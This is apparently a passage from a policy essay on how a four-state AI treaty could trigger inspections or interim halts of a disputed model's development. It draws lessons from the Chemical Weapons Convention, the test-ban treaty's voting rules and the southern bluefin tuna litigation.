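Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and give them some access to the site itself within 108 hours of their arrival, though it can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the complaint.

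The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes an inspection harder to start, because at least 30 of the 51 members of its planned Executive Council would have to approve one within 96 hours of the request. The inspectors would then send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection would continue unless a majority of the Council voted to stop it.

| Decision | If the members can't agree | Votes needed for the opposite result |
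|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 against |
| Start of a nuclear test ban inspection | It doesn't start | 30 of 51 in favour |
| Continuation of a nuclear test ban inspection | It continues | 26 of 51 against |
| Relief from UN sanctions on Iran after a complaint | It ends | 9 of 15 in favour, with no veto |
| Appointment of a WTO appeal judge | The seat stays empty | No member objecting |

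Suppose that 22 members of the test ban council favour an inspection, 20 oppose it and 9 abstain. The inspection can't start, because starting one takes 30 votes. If the council split the same way over whether to continue an inspection already under way, it would go on, because stopping it takes 26 votes.

This two-stage rule suits cases where the first evidence is weak but an inspection soon produces more, and it might also suit a threshold dispute. The states could require a strong majority to begin an intrusive investigation of D's staff and records, then let it run unless a majority voted to end it. The rule would be a poor way to start a halt if the model could do permanent damage while A, B and C looked for votes.

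Copying the chemical rule would need more care, because its three-quarters threshold can have odd results in a small group. With four states, blocking a request would take three votes. If B accused D and neither could vote, only A and C would remain, too few to block a request. If the standing panel made the accusation and only D had to abstain, A, B and C could block it only if all three agreed. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the opposite problem, since it requires consensus for an inspection and a single objection could therefore block one.

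No state has used either procedure. The test ban treaty has not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The chemical convention has been in force since 1997, so the lack of challenge inspections is harder to explain. The threat of inspection may deter violations, but governments have also held back when they suspected one. Many doubted for years that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, yet none demanded a challenge inspection. They relied on less confrontational visits and questions instead.

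An accuser may fear that inspectors will find nothing, that it will have to reveal its intelligence sources, or that the other side will demand an inspection in return. The convention also allows the Council to consider billing the accuser for an abusive request. Governments may therefore leave even an easy trigger unused if they have to use it openly against each other. This is a reason for giving the trigger to the joint laboratory's standing panel, whose testers would routinely examine every checkpoint.

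### A fishing ban from a court without jurisdiction

Southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish, was badly depleted by the 1980s. In 1993, Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed to manage it through a commission in which each had a veto. The commission inherited a total catch limit of 11,750 tonnes a year, of which Japan could catch 6,065. Japan thought the stock was recovering and wanted a higher limit. When the others disagreed, Japan began an "experimental" fishing programme in 1998, on top of its quota, to gather evidence.

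Japan argued that continuing to fish, as an experiment, would reduce the uncertainty about the stock. Australia and New Zealand thought that the experiment was largely commercial fishing and that it endangered the fish whose numbers it was supposed to measure.

Australia and New Zealand took the case to arbitration under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Setting up an arbitral tribunal takes months, so the convention lets the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg issue temporary orders first. The two countries asked for an order on 30 July 1999 and received it on 27 August. The judges said that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but that the parties should act with prudence and caution to prevent serious harm to the fish stock.

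The order was close to a partial freeze. Each country had to keep to its last agreed quota, and none could run an experimental programme unless the others consented or the experimental catch counted against that quota. This condition meant the judges did not have to decide whether the fishing was really science. Japan could do as many experiments as it liked if it caught fewer fish elsewhere. In a partial freeze, the joint laboratory could similarly give D a small fixed allowance of computing power for work on the disputed model and count every run against it, whatever D called the run.

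A quota works only if someone can measure the catch. In 2006, reviews for the commission found evidence that large amounts of southern bluefin tuna had gone unreported for many years, and Japan accepted a cut in its quota to 3,000 tonnes. Computing power should be easier to measure than a fish catch, at least on chips that all four states can monitor.

On 4 August 2000, after the order had been in force for about 11 months, the arbitrators found by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction. The dispute clause in the 1993 fishing agreement allowed binding settlement only if all the parties consented, and the majority read this as excluding the compulsory procedure in the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The arbitrators revoked the order, and nobody ever ruled on whether Japan's experiment had been lawful.

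To issue a temporary order, the Hamburg judges needed to find only that, at first sight, the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction, because a full answer would have taken too long. The same standard is reasonable for a threshold dispute, but it means that an interim halt can bind a state for most of a year before anyone establishes that the state never agreed to the procedure. The four states should put one dispute clause in their founding agreement and state that it overrides any clause in their other treaties. They could also give the arbiters ten days to decide any objection to their authority before the testing begins.

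The order may still have been useful. Japan's experimental fishing stopped while the order was in force, and the arbitrators thought the proceedings had brought the parties closer together. Japan, Australia and New Zealand agreed on a joint research programme in 2001. Japan complied with the order although nobody could have forced it to, probably because it expected to share the fishery with the other two countries for decades.

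A state with more at stake may not comply. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued them. Two years later the court found it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's central claim about the use of force. D's government would probably see the stakes of a 90-day halt as closer to those of a fishing quota than a war, but that could change if it came to believe the model would determine its military position for a generation.
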